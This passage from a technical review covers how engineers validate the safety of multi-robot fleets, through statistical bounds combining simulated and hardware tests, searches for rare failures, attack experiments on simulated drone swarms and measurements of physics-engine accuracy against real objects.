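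But the 60 paired tests include 60 clean hardware runs, which by themselves limit the real rate to 0.05, so the 3,000 simulated runs have added nothing. Strictly, the combined limit is slightly worse, at about 0.06, because each of its two parts can be wrong, and keeping the total chance of error at 5% means allowing each part only 2.5%. Three million simulated runs would hardly change this, since nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 60 pairs.

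Vincent and colleagues derive a limit of the same form by adding to the simulated rate an allowance for how much higher the real rate might be. They leave the user to choose the allowance, which they say may be difficult. Little published evidence exists to guide that choice. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for robots and other physical systems, notes that whether a simulated pass transfers "is rarely measured".

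Simulation could contribute more if paired tests from earlier projects still applied. A company with 3,000 clean paired tests of last year's software might run the new version 3,000 times in simulation and add the two limits to get about 0.002. This assumes that simulation misses no more failures in the new software than in the old. A new planner that drives closer to other vehicles could break that assumption, because small errors in braking distance would then cause collisions that the old planner avoided.

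### Correcting a large simulated sample with a small paired one

Simulation can be more useful when failures are common enough to appear in the paired tests. The engineers can then measure how far the simulator is off on average and correct for it. Prediction-powered inference, a general statistical method, combines a large set of cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Score each run 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. With N simulated runs and n paired tests, the estimate is

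real failure rate ≈ average of the N simulated scores + average of (hardware score − simulated score) over the n pairs

If 300 of 3,000 simulated runs fail, and missed failures outnumber false alarms by one in the 60 pairs, the estimate is 0.1 + 1/60, or about 0.117.

The gain depends on how closely the paired scores agree. If Y is the hardware score, F the simulated score and ρ the correlation between them, the variance of the estimate is

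[Var(Y) + Var(F) − 2ρ√(Var(Y)Var(F))] / n + Var(F) / N

When the real and simulated failure rates are both 0.1, each variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With a correlation of 0.8, 60 pairs and 3,000 simulated runs, the standard error is about 0.025. The 60 hardware runs alone would give √(0.09/60), or about 0.039. Below a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the paired scores varies more than the hardware score, so the correction makes the estimate worse.

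Control variates avoid that loss by giving the simulated scores a weight β, which shrinks when they predict little:

real failure rate ≈ average of (Y − βF) over the pairs + β × average of F over the simulated runs

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best weight the variance is

Var(Y)/n × [1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)]

where N counts simulated runs outside the pairs. The bracket is never more than 1, so simulation cannot hurt if the weight is right. With both failure rates at 0.1, the formulas give these standard errors for 60 pairs and 3,000 further simulated runs:

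| Correlation | Recall | Without weight | With best weight | Hardware alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.039 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.039 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.039 |

Even a simulator that predicts about half of the hardware failures barely improves on the 60 hardware runs. In practice the engineers must also estimate the weight from the 60 pairs, and the estimate is rough because the pairs include only about six failures.

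The published savings vary as widely as the table suggests. Luo and colleagues estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle from 138 recorded drives through intersections, a simulated copy of each, and 781 further simulated drives. The correlation between the real and simulated distances was 0.995. Reaching the same precision with real drives alone would have taken 807 of them, nearly six times as many. Their simulator reconstructed the recorded scenes from the logs, which makes such close agreement much easier to reach than in a warehouse built from a scene file.

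The same method barely helped with a four-legged robot. Over 200 paired tests of how accurately it followed speed commands, the correlation between simulated and hardware results was only 0.07. Training a model on 50 of the pairs to predict the hardware result from the simulated result and the command raised the correlation to 0.62, enough for 145 pairs to replace 200 hardware tests. Including the 50 training pairs brings the total to 195, a saving of only five hardware tests.

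In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had a physical arm and a simulated copy pick up the same toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.72 between real and simulated scores, adding 700 simulations cut the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. This reduced the number of hardware trials needed by about a quarter. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was about a fifth, and further simulations stopped helping after about 500. When they left out the hardest starting position, the correlation and the benefit both fell to about zero.

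To improve the correlation, the researchers used the same random seed for the policy on both sides and averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions. A team test could similarly average over repeated runs with different message timing. Engineers could also compare the closest distance between vehicles instead of pass-or-fail results, since distances differ in every run while collisions are rare. That would estimate the average distance precisely, but a fleet can keep a comfortable average and still have a few collisions. Luo and colleagues state that their method covers averages, not rare, severe cases.

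All of these methods require the paired tests to be a random sample of the conditions. *X4Val* (2026) trains a model to predict real results from unpaired data, so the tests need not match scenario by scenario. According to Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, *X4Val*'s guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, which is a serious restriction when hardware tests are few.

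### When no failures appear in the pairs

If all 60 paired tests pass both in simulation and on hardware, every difference is zero. The corrected estimate then equals the simulated failure rate, and by the usual formula the pairs add nothing to its error. Reporting that zero would be dangerous, because a missed-failure rate of 0.05 would still produce 60 pairs without a missed failure about one time in twenty.

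Badithela and colleagues warn of a related problem with control variates. The variance estimated from a small sample can be too low, which may make the interval too narrow. When they tested this using one simulator in place of reality, the intervals contained the true average less often as they added simulated runs. Their method uses intervals that are valid for any sample size, provided the scores lie within known limits.

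Chen and Weng take a different approach, in which only hardware results count as evidence. To test a candidate value μ for the real failure rate, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against μ before each hardware run. If the run scores y, the gambler's money changes by a factor of

1 + λ(y − μ)

where λ is the stake. If μ is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The engineers can therefore reject any μ against which the gambler reaches 20. The remaining values form the confidence interval. Simulators help only to choose the stake. A bad simulator leads to poor bets and a wide interval, but the interval is still valid, and the engineers may check it after every run and stop whenever they like.

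When every hardware run is clean, this method gives about the same bound as the 3/n rule. The largest permitted stake against μ multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − μ) after each pass. After 60 passes, the money has grown 20-fold only if μ is at least 0.049. No better bets are possible even with a perfect simulator, so 60 clean hardware runs still cannot establish a failure rate below about 0.05.

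The method does better when results vary. Across synthetic data and tests of a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a mobile arm, it narrowed the intervals by about half compared with other valid methods, though by only 10% in the first ten trials. For the four-legged robot and the arm, the "simulators" were a collection of made-up distributions with different averages and spreads, so the gain there came from sensible guesses about the results, not from simulated physics. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) had earlier used betting to improve a single estimate without giving an interval.

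When robot software is updated, operating records from the current version provide another source of evidence. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses these records to judge a new version before deployment. If the old software brakes in 20% of cases in some situation and the new software would brake in 40%, each braking action recorded in that situation counts double. These weights multiply over successive actions, and the weighted records give an upper limit on the new version's expected safety cost. The guarantee does not depend on the accuracy of the simulator used to train the new version. It also holds across repeated updates, because the method divides one total allowance for error among all future tests.

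The method requires current software that is already safe, known limits on costs and weights, and a new version that the developers trained without using the current version's records. The software must also choose its actions at random with known probabilities, which a conventional route planner does not do. For a team, the weights could quickly become unmanageable. If ten robots update together and each takes one action that is twice as likely under the new software, the combined weight is already 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three simulated benchmarks, which do not show whether it would work for a fleet.

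### Building the measured gap into the simulator

Engineers can also measure how wrong the simulator is and make the simulated robots cope with errors of that size. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this in four steps:

1. Send a physical robot to a random position, give it a random command and compare its new state with the model's prediction one time step later.
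2. Repeat this many times and take the largest error as the measured gap.
3. Add a random error of up to that size to every step of the simulation.
4. Run the controller in random scenarios with these errors and record the worst result.

After 600 comparisons, the counting argument gave 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of further one-step errors would be no larger than the largest so far. After 300 simulated runs without a crash, it gave the same confidence that at least 99% of such runs would be safe.

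They applied this to a small wheeled robot that had to avoid fixed obstacles and three other moving robots, and to a four-legged robot among fixed obstacles. All 40 hardware runs of the wheeled robot and all 10 of the four-legged robot succeeded. By themselves, these runs put upper bounds of about 0.07 and 0.26 on the failure rates. The moving robots did not react to the one under test, so the experiment did not cover the mutual influence that makes a robot team hard to test.

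The guarantee is also weaker for a whole journey than for a single step. Each step has a chance of up to 0.005 of exceeding the measured gap, and a scenario lasted up to 200 steps. Over 200 steps these chances add up to 1, so without further assumptions the theory allows every journey of that length to exceed the gap at some point. The comparisons in step 1 must also come from the same mix of positions and commands that the robot meets in use. For the wheeled robot, the measured gap was 0.198, in a measure that combines position and heading, although the robot moved less than a centimetre per step. A controller that copes with such large errors at every step has a wide safety margin, which may explain the clean hardware runs better than the theorem does.

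The gap can also differ between environments. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) used a similar two-stage method and could tell environments apart by the size of their gaps. Engineers who measure braking errors on dry concrete would have to measure them again on a wet loading dock. They would need to measure errors in A's and B's motion together with errors in the age of their messages, because a late message is most dangerous when the receiving vehicle also brakes badly.

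### Searching for rare failures

Random runs are an inefficient way to find a rare collision. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, point out that an obstacle in one place may be dangerous only when other obstacles are in particular places too. Search methods therefore use the results of earlier runs to choose the next scenario.

Falsification looks for the scenario with the smallest safety margin. For a scenario x at the crossing, the margin might be

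r(x) = smallest distance between A and B during the run − required distance

The algorithm changes the delay, speeds and starting positions to make r(x) as small as possible, and a negative value is a safety violation. A pass-or-fail score would provide little guidance for this search, because a miss by 20 centimetres and a miss by 2 metres would both be passes. The algorithm can use the distance to choose which scenario to vary next.

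Falsification often returns far-fetched scenarios, since nothing in r(x) favours a likely disturbance over an unlikely one. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues applied to aircraft collision-avoidance software in 2015, looks for the most likely way to fail. Among all sequences of disturbances that end in a collision, it seeks the one that maximises

log p(d₁) + log p(d₂) + … + log p(d_T)

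where p(d_t) is the probability of the disturbance at step t. Suppose A and B collide either after a single long delay with a probability of 0.001 or after six position errors in a row, each with a probability of 0.1. The six errors together have a probability of one in a million, so the method prefers the long delay. Engineers would usually want to repair that first.

Hodge and colleagues use language models to propose scenarios. A second model criticises each proposal, the simulator scores the revised version, and the first model then either varies a promising scenario or proposes a new one. This method can use written safety requirements, which a numerical search cannot, but it does not optimise the probability of a failure.

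None of these searches gives a failure rate. A search that finds 40 collisions in 1,000 runs has concentrated on dangerous scenarios, so the rate on the floor may be far below 4%. The 3/n rule does not apply to a search that finds none in 3,000 runs, because each run depends on earlier ones and the scenarios are not sampled from real conditions. All of its runs may have been near one harmless close pass. Any collision a search finds is still valuable as a specific scenario to repeat on hardware.

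Importance sampling does give a rate. The engineers deliberately produce dangerous conditions too often, then reduce the weight of each failure to match:

simulated failure rate ≈ (1/n) × sum over failed runs of p(x)/q(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of scenario x on the floor and q(x) is its probability in the test. The aim is to choose q so that the estimate varies as little as possible from one set of runs to the next. The best q would produce only failures, each in proportion to its real probability, but choosing it would require knowing all the failures in advance.

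Suppose long delays occur in one out of 1,000 real crossings, and the engineers produce them in half of 1,000 simulated runs. If 100 of the roughly 500 runs with long delays end in a collision, each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and the estimated rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002. Ordinary random runs would need about 550,000 attempts for the same precision. The estimate depends on the figure of one in 1,000, so if long delays are really ten times as common, the collision rate is also ten times as high. The estimate is also a rate in the simulator, so the engineers still have to add the probability of a missed failure.

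Hardware tests can follow the same principle. If searches in simulation suggest that long delays are the main danger, the engineers can run all 60 tests on crossings with long delays. Sixty runs without a failure put an upper bound of 0.05 on the failure rate in those conditions. Crossings with long delays make up a thousandth of all crossings, so they contribute at most 0.00005 to the overall failure rate. The other 99.9% of crossings need separate evidence, such as records of supervised operation, because the simulator may have missed a danger there.

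### How fault combinations grow with the team

Every additional robot makes the search larger. Consider ten robots with five possible faults each: a dead scanner, a late message, a wrong position, a stuck brake and a crashed program. If each robot has at most one fault at a time, the number of ways to choose k faulty robots and a fault for each is

C(10, k) × 5ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k robots out of ten. This gives 50 single faults, 1,125 pairs and 15,000 triples. With 50 robots there are 250 single faults, 30,625 pairs and 2.45 million triples.

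These figures leave out timing. If each fault can begin at any of 20 moments, the 1,125 pairs become 450,000 scenarios. At three and a half minutes each, they would take about three years on one machine. That run time comes from a three-robot simulation, and a ten-robot simulation would probably run more slowly.

Engineers can cover 45 pairs in one run by giving all ten robots a fault at once. Some pairs inevitably repeat from run to run, so covering all 1,125 takes more than 25 runs, but a few dozen are enough if timing is ignored. However, one fault can hide another. If a crashed program stops A before the crossing, engineers can't learn from that run what A's stuck brake would have done to B.

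If faults occur independently, the engineers can skip most of the larger combinations. Suppose each of the 50 faults has a probability of 0.001 in any run. Some pair then occurs in roughly one run in 900, and some triple in about one in 67,000. Even if every triple caused a collision, the untested triples would add at most 0.000015 to the failure rate.

Robots that share software and a network do not fail independently. A wireless outage with a probability of 0.001 delays messages to all ten robots at once, and is about 67 times as likely as all the independent triples combined. A bug in the shared localisation program can give every robot a wrong position on the same day. Testing each of the five faults in all ten robots at once takes only five scenarios before timing is added, so it makes sense to run these before the 1,125 pairs.

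## Experiments on simulated teams under attack and failure

Researchers have disabled, deceived and obstructed simulated robot teams to see how they fail. Most of these teams are made up of drones, and most of the simulators are much simpler than Isaac Sim. The researchers control both the robots and the disturbance, so they can rerun the mission without the disturbance and check whether the failure disappears.

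### Broken robots and late messages

One broken robot can stop a team whose other members still work. Jung, Ahad and colleagues, in *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, found an example in SocraticSwarm, a program in which drones search an area and bid for tasks in an auction. In a simulated team of eight, the auction did not exclude crashed drones, so a crashed drone could receive a task and the program would wait indefinitely for it to finish. A ten-line code change that took tasks back from crashed drones solved the problem. A test that checks only for collisions would record the crash but miss the standstill.

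A robot that still runs but cannot keep up causes a different problem, because its neighbours may steer by it. Shefi (2025) simulated swarms that use a locust-inspired approach to move together, relying only on what each robot sees. The robots stop and start at intervals, which helps them spot and avoid a neighbour that has fallen behind. Shefi reports that the swarm's resilience improved dramatically in physics-based simulations, and the method tolerates some mistakes about which robots are faulty.

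A lost or late message leaves a robot with an old position for its neighbour. At the warehouse crossing, a half-second delay made vehicle B appear to A 75 centimetres behind its true position. Unless A's software checks the timestamp, it treats an old position like a false one, so engineers can also learn something about delays from experiments with false positions. These experiments are an imperfect substitute for testing delays, because a false position can be anywhere, not only somewhere the robot has already passed.

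### False positions in drone swarms

In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) gave one drone in a simulated swarm a false GPS position and looked for harm to the others. They used the drone swarm simulator SwarmLab, with teams of 5, 10 or 15 drones. The false position was 5 or 10 metres to one side of the true one.

Each drone calculates its velocity by adding several component velocities. One points towards the destination, others keep it away from obstacles and other drones, and others hold the group together. In a five-drone example, the false GPS readings make drone 4 drift away from drone 5, which is about to pass an obstacle. The components that hold the group together then pull drone 5 after drone 4. This pull is stronger than the push away from the obstacle, so drone 5 hits the obstacle. Drone 5's own GPS is correct throughout,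 so engineers who examined only the crashed drone's sensors would not find the cause.

The researchers ran 100 missions for each team size and each false distance. Without false data, no mission ended in a collision. They counted a mission with false data as a failure if any drone other than the one with the false position collided or stopped making progress, but they excluded collisions involving the drone with the false position. They used two search tools to test two published control algorithms, Vicsek and Olfati-Saber. The table gives the share of missions in which each tool found a failure.

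| Algorithm and search tool | False distance | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek, first tool | 5 m | 21% | 36% | 54% |
| Vicsek, first tool | 10 m | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| Vicsek, second tool | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek, second tool | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber, first tool | 5 or 10 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Olfati-Saber, second tool | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
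| Olfati-Saber, second tool | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

The second tool found failures in 86.5% of the Olfati-Saber swarm's missions in the same settings. Engineers who had only the first tool might have concluded that this swarm was safe. The first tool relied on a model of which drones influence which, and that model did not suit this swarm. Its search method could also skip the right values unless it was carefully tuned. The second tool simulated each pair of drones with and without the false data, which took about four times as many runs as the first tool on the Vicsek swarm, where both tools worked.

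Larger teams failed more often, but the experiment does not separate the effects of team size and crowding. All the teams started within the same 50-metre range, so 15 drones flew closer together than five. The table also cannot show which algorithm is safer, because the two swarms had different missions. The Vicsek swarm had to pass one obstacle on its way to a destination, while the Olfati-Saber swarm explored an area with 14.

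Yao and colleagues reran every failure from the first tool and confirmed all of them, but in the same simulator. The simulation had no wind, and the drones avoided collisions using GPS alone. Thirty real drones had already flown successfully with the Vicsek algorithm, so good results in normal flight do not rule out this kind of failure. The simulation cannot establish whether those drones would have collided after a false reading.

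*Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* (Yeke, Pant and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks that put false positions in the messages robots send each other. The team's tool, Raven, searches for a few false messages that would cause a chosen kind of harm, varying when they are sent and what position they report. The team applied it to two collision-avoidance methods: ORCA, which calculates a safe velocity from the neighbours' positions and speeds, and GLAS, which learned its behaviour from examples. They used a simple Python simulator and a more detailed one that combined Gazebo with PX4, a widely used drone autopilot.

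The researchers looked for five outcomes: collisions between robots, collisions with obstacles, long delays, deadlock, and a robot straying into an area it would normally avoid. None of these occurred without false messages. With five false messages, Raven produced the intended outcome in 99 of 100 attempts. Against ORCA, one false message was enough to cause any of the five outcomes, because ORCA can change a robot's velocity abruptly after a single update. GLAS reacted more smoothly, and three of the five outcomes took at least three messages.

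Random false messages caused collisions much less often. In ten attempts each with one, five and ten random messages, the collision rates were 0%, 10% and 20%. The researchers also tried the first swarm tool (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) on a team of three robots. It found no collisions in settings where Raven found them every time. The older tool could only shift a position sideways by a constant distance, and it worked only if the two robots passed an obstacle on different sides.

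Some failures depended on precise timing. In one case, a false message six seconds into the run caused a deadlock. Yeke and colleagues repeated the run five times with the message up to two seconds early or late, and the deadlock occurred three times. Messages at seven and eight seconds didn't cause a deadlock because the robots had already passed the obstacle. An error of one second in the simulated arrival times could therefore lead to a wrong prediction of whether a message causes a deadlock.

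The researchers also used simulation to test a standard detector for false GPS readings. At its best threshold, it caught 89% of them but also raised an alarm on 19% of normal readings. An operator would probably switch off a detector with so many false alarms. Even without false data, robots steered by GLAS collided after their radius setting increased from 0.15 to 0.5. A company that adds a wider vehicle to its fleet could run into the same problem.

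### Disturbed observations in Isaac Gym

In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) disturbed the observations of controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Such controllers learn by trial and error to earn a higher score, called the reward. The "safe" methods in this study also had to keep a second score, the safety cost, below a limit.

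Their most detailed results come from a task in Isaac Gym, Isaac Lab's predecessor. The task's six agents are parts of two robot hands that turn objects together. A safety violation occurs when one particular finger moves beyond its permitted range, and each time step in that position adds one to the cost. The researchers disturbed the observations of up to three agents by a small, limited amount. The table gives the average cost per run with three agents disturbed.

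| Learning method | No disturbance | Random disturbance | Disturbance chosen to raise the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 46.8 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 |

A test with random noise would have missed nearly all of the added danger for the first two methods, but for the other two, random noise was as harmful as the disturbance chosen to cause harm. Tests with random noise are easy to run, so it makes sense to run them first, but a good result is only weak evidence about the worst case.

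With MACPO, random noise lowered the reward from 526 to 497, while the chosen disturbance left it slightly above normal at 538. An engineer who monitored only task performance might notice the random noise but would miss the chosen disturbance, even though the safety cost had doubled.

The researchers also proved an upper limit on the extra cost. For a single time step, the limit grows in proportion to the size of the disturbance and to the square of the number of disturbed agents, so going from one agent to three raises it ninefold. The measured cost rose much less; for MAPPO-Lag, it went from 8.3 to 21.4, about two and a half times as much. The limit is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the danger grows with the size of a team.

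The researchers needed access to the controllers' internals to choose the disturbances. An outside attacker may not have this access, but the developers do, so they can use the method as a test. The results are less informative about a fleet, because the parts of a hand are physically joined, do not depend on a wireless network and cannot block each other in an aisle. The second task splits one running robot into six agents. Only the third, a road intersection in a simple driving simulator, has separate vehicles.

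### Robots that do not cooperate

A robot can also disrupt a team just by getting in its way. Jung and colleagues tested this by sending extra drones into simulated missions to obstruct the team without ramming it. They tested four swarm programs with 4, 8, 10 and 15 drones, for 24 hours each, using simulators adapted from the programs' own. A mission failed if a drone crashed or if the team took more than about twice its normal time, which they had measured in 100 undisturbed runs. Collisions with the extra drones did not count as failures.

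The search found 42 distinct failures, and the programs' developers acknowledged all of them. Some came from badly balanced rules. In Adaptive Swarm, which moves a group of drones to a destination, a drone separated from the group would fly straight back to it, even through a wall, because the pull towards the group grew with distance. In SocraticSwarm, the drones avoided outside objects so strongly that they hit each other.

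The repairs provide the study's best evidence about causes. For Adaptive Swarm, the researchers traced 20 distinct failures to six flaws, repaired one flaw at a time and reran the 24-hour search. Each repair eliminated the failures it targeted, but some made others more common. When the researchers made the drones react more strongly to obstacles, slow missions disappeared, but runs in which the group left a drone behind and got stuck rose from 242 to 453. With all six repairs, two conflicted and three distinct failures remained. After the researchers adjusted the settings, another 24-hour search found no failures.

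Such a sequence would be hard to run on real drones, since the unrepaired program alone produced 1,554 failed missions. But the result also depends on the scene. When the researchers removed a moving obstacle from the Adaptive Swarm mission, four of the 20 failures no longer appeared. The programs also may not represent commercial fleets. The researchers started with 46 published algorithms with code, could run only 26, and kept the four in which the drones cooperated and could respond to outside objects.

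*RSFuzz* (2024) also uses interfering drones, but guides the search by how close the swarm comes to breaking rules about its behaviour. For teams built on ROS, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) developed a way to find where one untrustworthy robot could cause harm. This matters for fleets with robots from several companies, because no single company can check all the software.

Robot teams directed by language models exchange written messages as well as positions. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated such teams in Isaac Sim 4.5 with ROS 2 Humble and found that unsafe behaviour can spread between robots through these messages (*Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*).

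### Opponents that learn to win

Engineers can train an opponent that reacts to whatever the team does, instead of searching for one harmful message or movement. *HARL-A* (Peterson, Allred and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for this built in Isaac Lab, so its physics is close to what a test in Isaac Sim would use. Teams can mix different kinds of robots. In one of the three games, a sumo contest, each team has one four-legged robot and one wheeled rover and tries to push the other team out of a ring. The other two are football and a contest between a drone and small tanks that try to hit it with simulated lasers.

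To measure progress, the researchers saved the policies at intervals during training and tested each against one fixed early policy in 1,000 parallel copies of the game. Win rates rose in all three games. In the sumo contest, the rovers learned to drive at the legs of opposing walking robots, while the walking robots learned to drag the rovers out of the ring. Nobody had assigned these roles, and the reward depended only on which team left the ring.

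The experiment is a safety test of the early policy, which stayed fixed while its opponent trained. The opponent's rising win rate means that training found more and more ways to beat the early policy, and each defeat shows a weakness in it, at least in the simulator. The win rate does not show that the winning policy is safe, because a policy can beat a familiar opponent and lose to a new one. The project's page, *A Framework for Scalable Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Adversarial RL in IsaacLab*, describes the trained policies as robust, but the paper lists robustness to new opponents among the things still to measure.

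For a warehouse fleet, engineers could keep the fleet's software fixed and train one extra vehicle to make the others collide. They would have to limit its speed, braking and position to what a real vehicle could do. They would also have to exclude, as the drone studies did, collisions that the extra vehicle causes by driving into the others. Without these restrictions, training would probably produce a vehicle that rams everything, and the engineers would learn nothing about the fleet's software.

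If the engineers then retrained the fleet against this opponent, the opponent would no longer be an independent test, because the fleet might have learned to handle only that vehicle's behavior. They would need to train another opponent from scratch against the finished fleet and count how often the new opponent succeeded.

This takes a great deal of computing. The published win rates required about 10 billion training steps. With four robots in the sumo contest, simulation speed stopped rising at around 5,000 parallel copies, while with a single robot it kept rising past 10,000. These robots ran learned policies on the graphics processor. The measured real-time factors for Isaac Sim suggest that a fleet in which every vehicle runs its own ROS 2 navigation software would be far slower to simulate.

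### No rate of failure on the floor

All of these experiments begin by assuming that something goes wrong. If a disturbance occurs in a share P(D) of missions and causes a failure in a share P(F | D) of those, then it contributes

failure rate from this disturbance = P(D) × P(F | D)

A company would have to estimate P(D) from its own operating records, because the simulation does not measure it. The search tools' success rates are not estimates of P(F | D), because Yao and colleagues' tools looked for a harmful pair of drones and a harmful duration in every mission. The Raven experiment used random messages, so its results come closer to an estimate of P(F | D), but with only ten attempts per setting that estimate is very uncertain.

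### Which failures depend on physics

Isaac Sim's detailed physics would have added little to some of these results. SocraticSwarm waits for a crashed drone regardless of the drone's weight, so a simulator only needs to represent that the drone has stopped. Other failures depend much more on how the robots move and make contact.

| Failure | What the simulator must get right |
|---|---|
| A team waits forever for a crashed drone | That the drone has stopped responding |
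| Two vehicles cross because a position arrived late | Message delays, speeds and distances |
| A false message causes a deadlock at an obstacle | The robots' arrival times |
| An exploring robot sees an obstacle too late | The camera's range and field of view, and the braking distance |
| A rover unbalances a walking robot | Contact forces, friction and motor strength |

In *SEAMLiS*, Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied the exploring robots in the fourth row, partly in Isaac Sim. Their robots can fly in one direction while pointing the camera in another, so a robot that turns its camera towards the most informative part of a building may fly sideways into an obstacle it has not seen. This software mistake causes a crash only if the robot cannot stop in time, so a simulator that overstates how quickly the robot can stop will hide some crashes. The researchers added a filter that turns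 the camera back towards the direction of travel when necessary, and the collisions with hidden obstacles disappeared.

Physics plays a limited role in the first rows of the table, which favours simulation. If a failure lies in messages or decisions, and the test runs the same software as the robot, the main cause is present both in simulation and on the robot. Such failures might transfer to hardware much better than failures that depend on contact. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) used an automated search to find 105 previously unknown, purely logical errors in PX4 and ArduPilot, another widely used autopilot. One could leave a drone flying on to its next waypoint after a command to pause, and others let commands send a drone into forbidden airspace. These are flaws in single drones, but if a team runs copies of the software, every member has them.

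The argument is plausible, but it is weaker for failures that depend on precise timing. The Raven deadlock came from a decision, yet a one-second delay prevented it. On real robots, a slower motor, a busy processor or the wireless network could cause such a difference in timing, and a simulator with excellent contact physics can still model all three incorrectly. Real robots may also have safeguards that the simulation leaves out, such as a camera that reveals a false position. The simulated failure would then be a false alarm, even though the simulation ran the same software as the real robots.

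Engineers can do a first check without hardware by rerunning each failure with slightly different friction, braking, processor delays and starting times, or in a second simulator. A failure that persists through these changes is more likely to transfer than one that disappears when a robot arrives a tenth of a second later. Yeke and colleagues reproduced one diversion in Gazebo with the PX4 autopilot and in a demonstration with three small drones, but a few chosen cases cannot show how often such failures transfer.

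To test this properly, engineers would separate message and decision failures from contact failures before running them on hardware, then compare precision, the share of each group that recurs on the same robots. Suppose 90% of message and decision failures recur, but only 60% of contact failures. The engineers would need about 32 failures of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to check in the logs that each hardware failure had the same cause as the simulated one, because a vehicle could hit the same shelf for a different reason. To compare recall as well, they would have to run scenarios that passed in simulation on the robots and sort any failures by cause.

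## Measurements of simulated parts against physical ones

A simulated collision may not happen on a real warehouse floor if the simulation models the tyres, motors, lidar, network or people inaccurately. Researchers can check each part separately by giving the simulated and physical versions the same input and comparing their outputs. Engineers then have to work out how any error would affect the result of a safety test.

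### Contact and collision shapes

Rigid bodies cannot overlap, and they push on each other only while they touch. Friction resists sliding up to a limit set by that push:

friction force ≤ μ × pushing force

Satisfying these rules exactly at every contact takes a lot of computation, so physics engines relax them. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) shows this for the common engines. An engine may, for example, let objects overlap slightly or stop calculating before the forces at all the contacts are consistent with one another. Many engines also replace a hard impact, which lasts a few milliseconds, with a single jump in velocity. The size of the jump depends on restitution, the share of its approach speed that an object keeps when it bounces.

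Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the most direct measurements for Isaac Sim in *GAUGE*. They recorded 20 real trials of each task with motion-capture cameras, measured the objects' mass, friction and restitution, and entered those values in Isaac Sim 6.0, leaving the other settings at their defaults. The table gives the simulation's error as a multiple of the typical difference between one real trial and the average real trial, so a value below 1 is within the experiment's normal variation.

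| Task | Isaac Sim with PhysX | Newton |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.17 | 20.04 |
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 1.95 |
| Plastic block falling onto a slope | 1.26 | 1.75 |
| Bouncing rubber ball | 15.63 | 22.71 |
| Shearing of soft foam | 26.13 | 26.57 |

The sliding results are encouraging for braking tests, provided that the engineers have measured the floor's friction. However, the real cube's path down the slope varied seven times as much as the ball's, which makes the cube's ratio look better. In absolute distance, the ball's error was still between three and four times the cube's. The variation also means that a real vehicle has a range of stopping distances on the same floor, while a simulation with one friction value gives only one.

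Among the tests with hard objects, PhysX did worst when several objects touched at once. In a Newton's cradle, a ball strikes a row of touching balls and the last one swings away with about 93% of the momentum. In Isaac Sim, the last ball carried only a fifth of the real momentum. If vehicle A bumps a row of touching trolleys, the last trolley might roll into B's aisle on the real floor but stay put in simulation, so the test would miss the failure. Trolleys are less springy than steel balls, so the error would probably be smaller. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) found a similar pattern in three other simulators in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*. Those simulators reproduced a cube landing without much bounce surprisingly well, but they generally failed to reproduce elasticity.

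*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* rates PhysX as less accurate than the MuJoCo engine, but in the turntable test PhysX was more accurate than Newton, which used MuJoCo's solver for rigid bodies in these tests. Neither engine is reliably better. Both also failed the cradle test, where Newton transferred about a quarter of the real momentum. A tester who reran the trolley collision in both engines might therefore get matching but wrong results.

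Errors can also come from the scene file. If nobody enters an object's mass, PhysX uses the density of water, with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and no bounce, according to *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026). An empty cardboard box 40 centimetres on each side then weighs 64 kilograms. A vehicle that would push the real box aside may stop against the simulated one, and the test will then miss any later collision.

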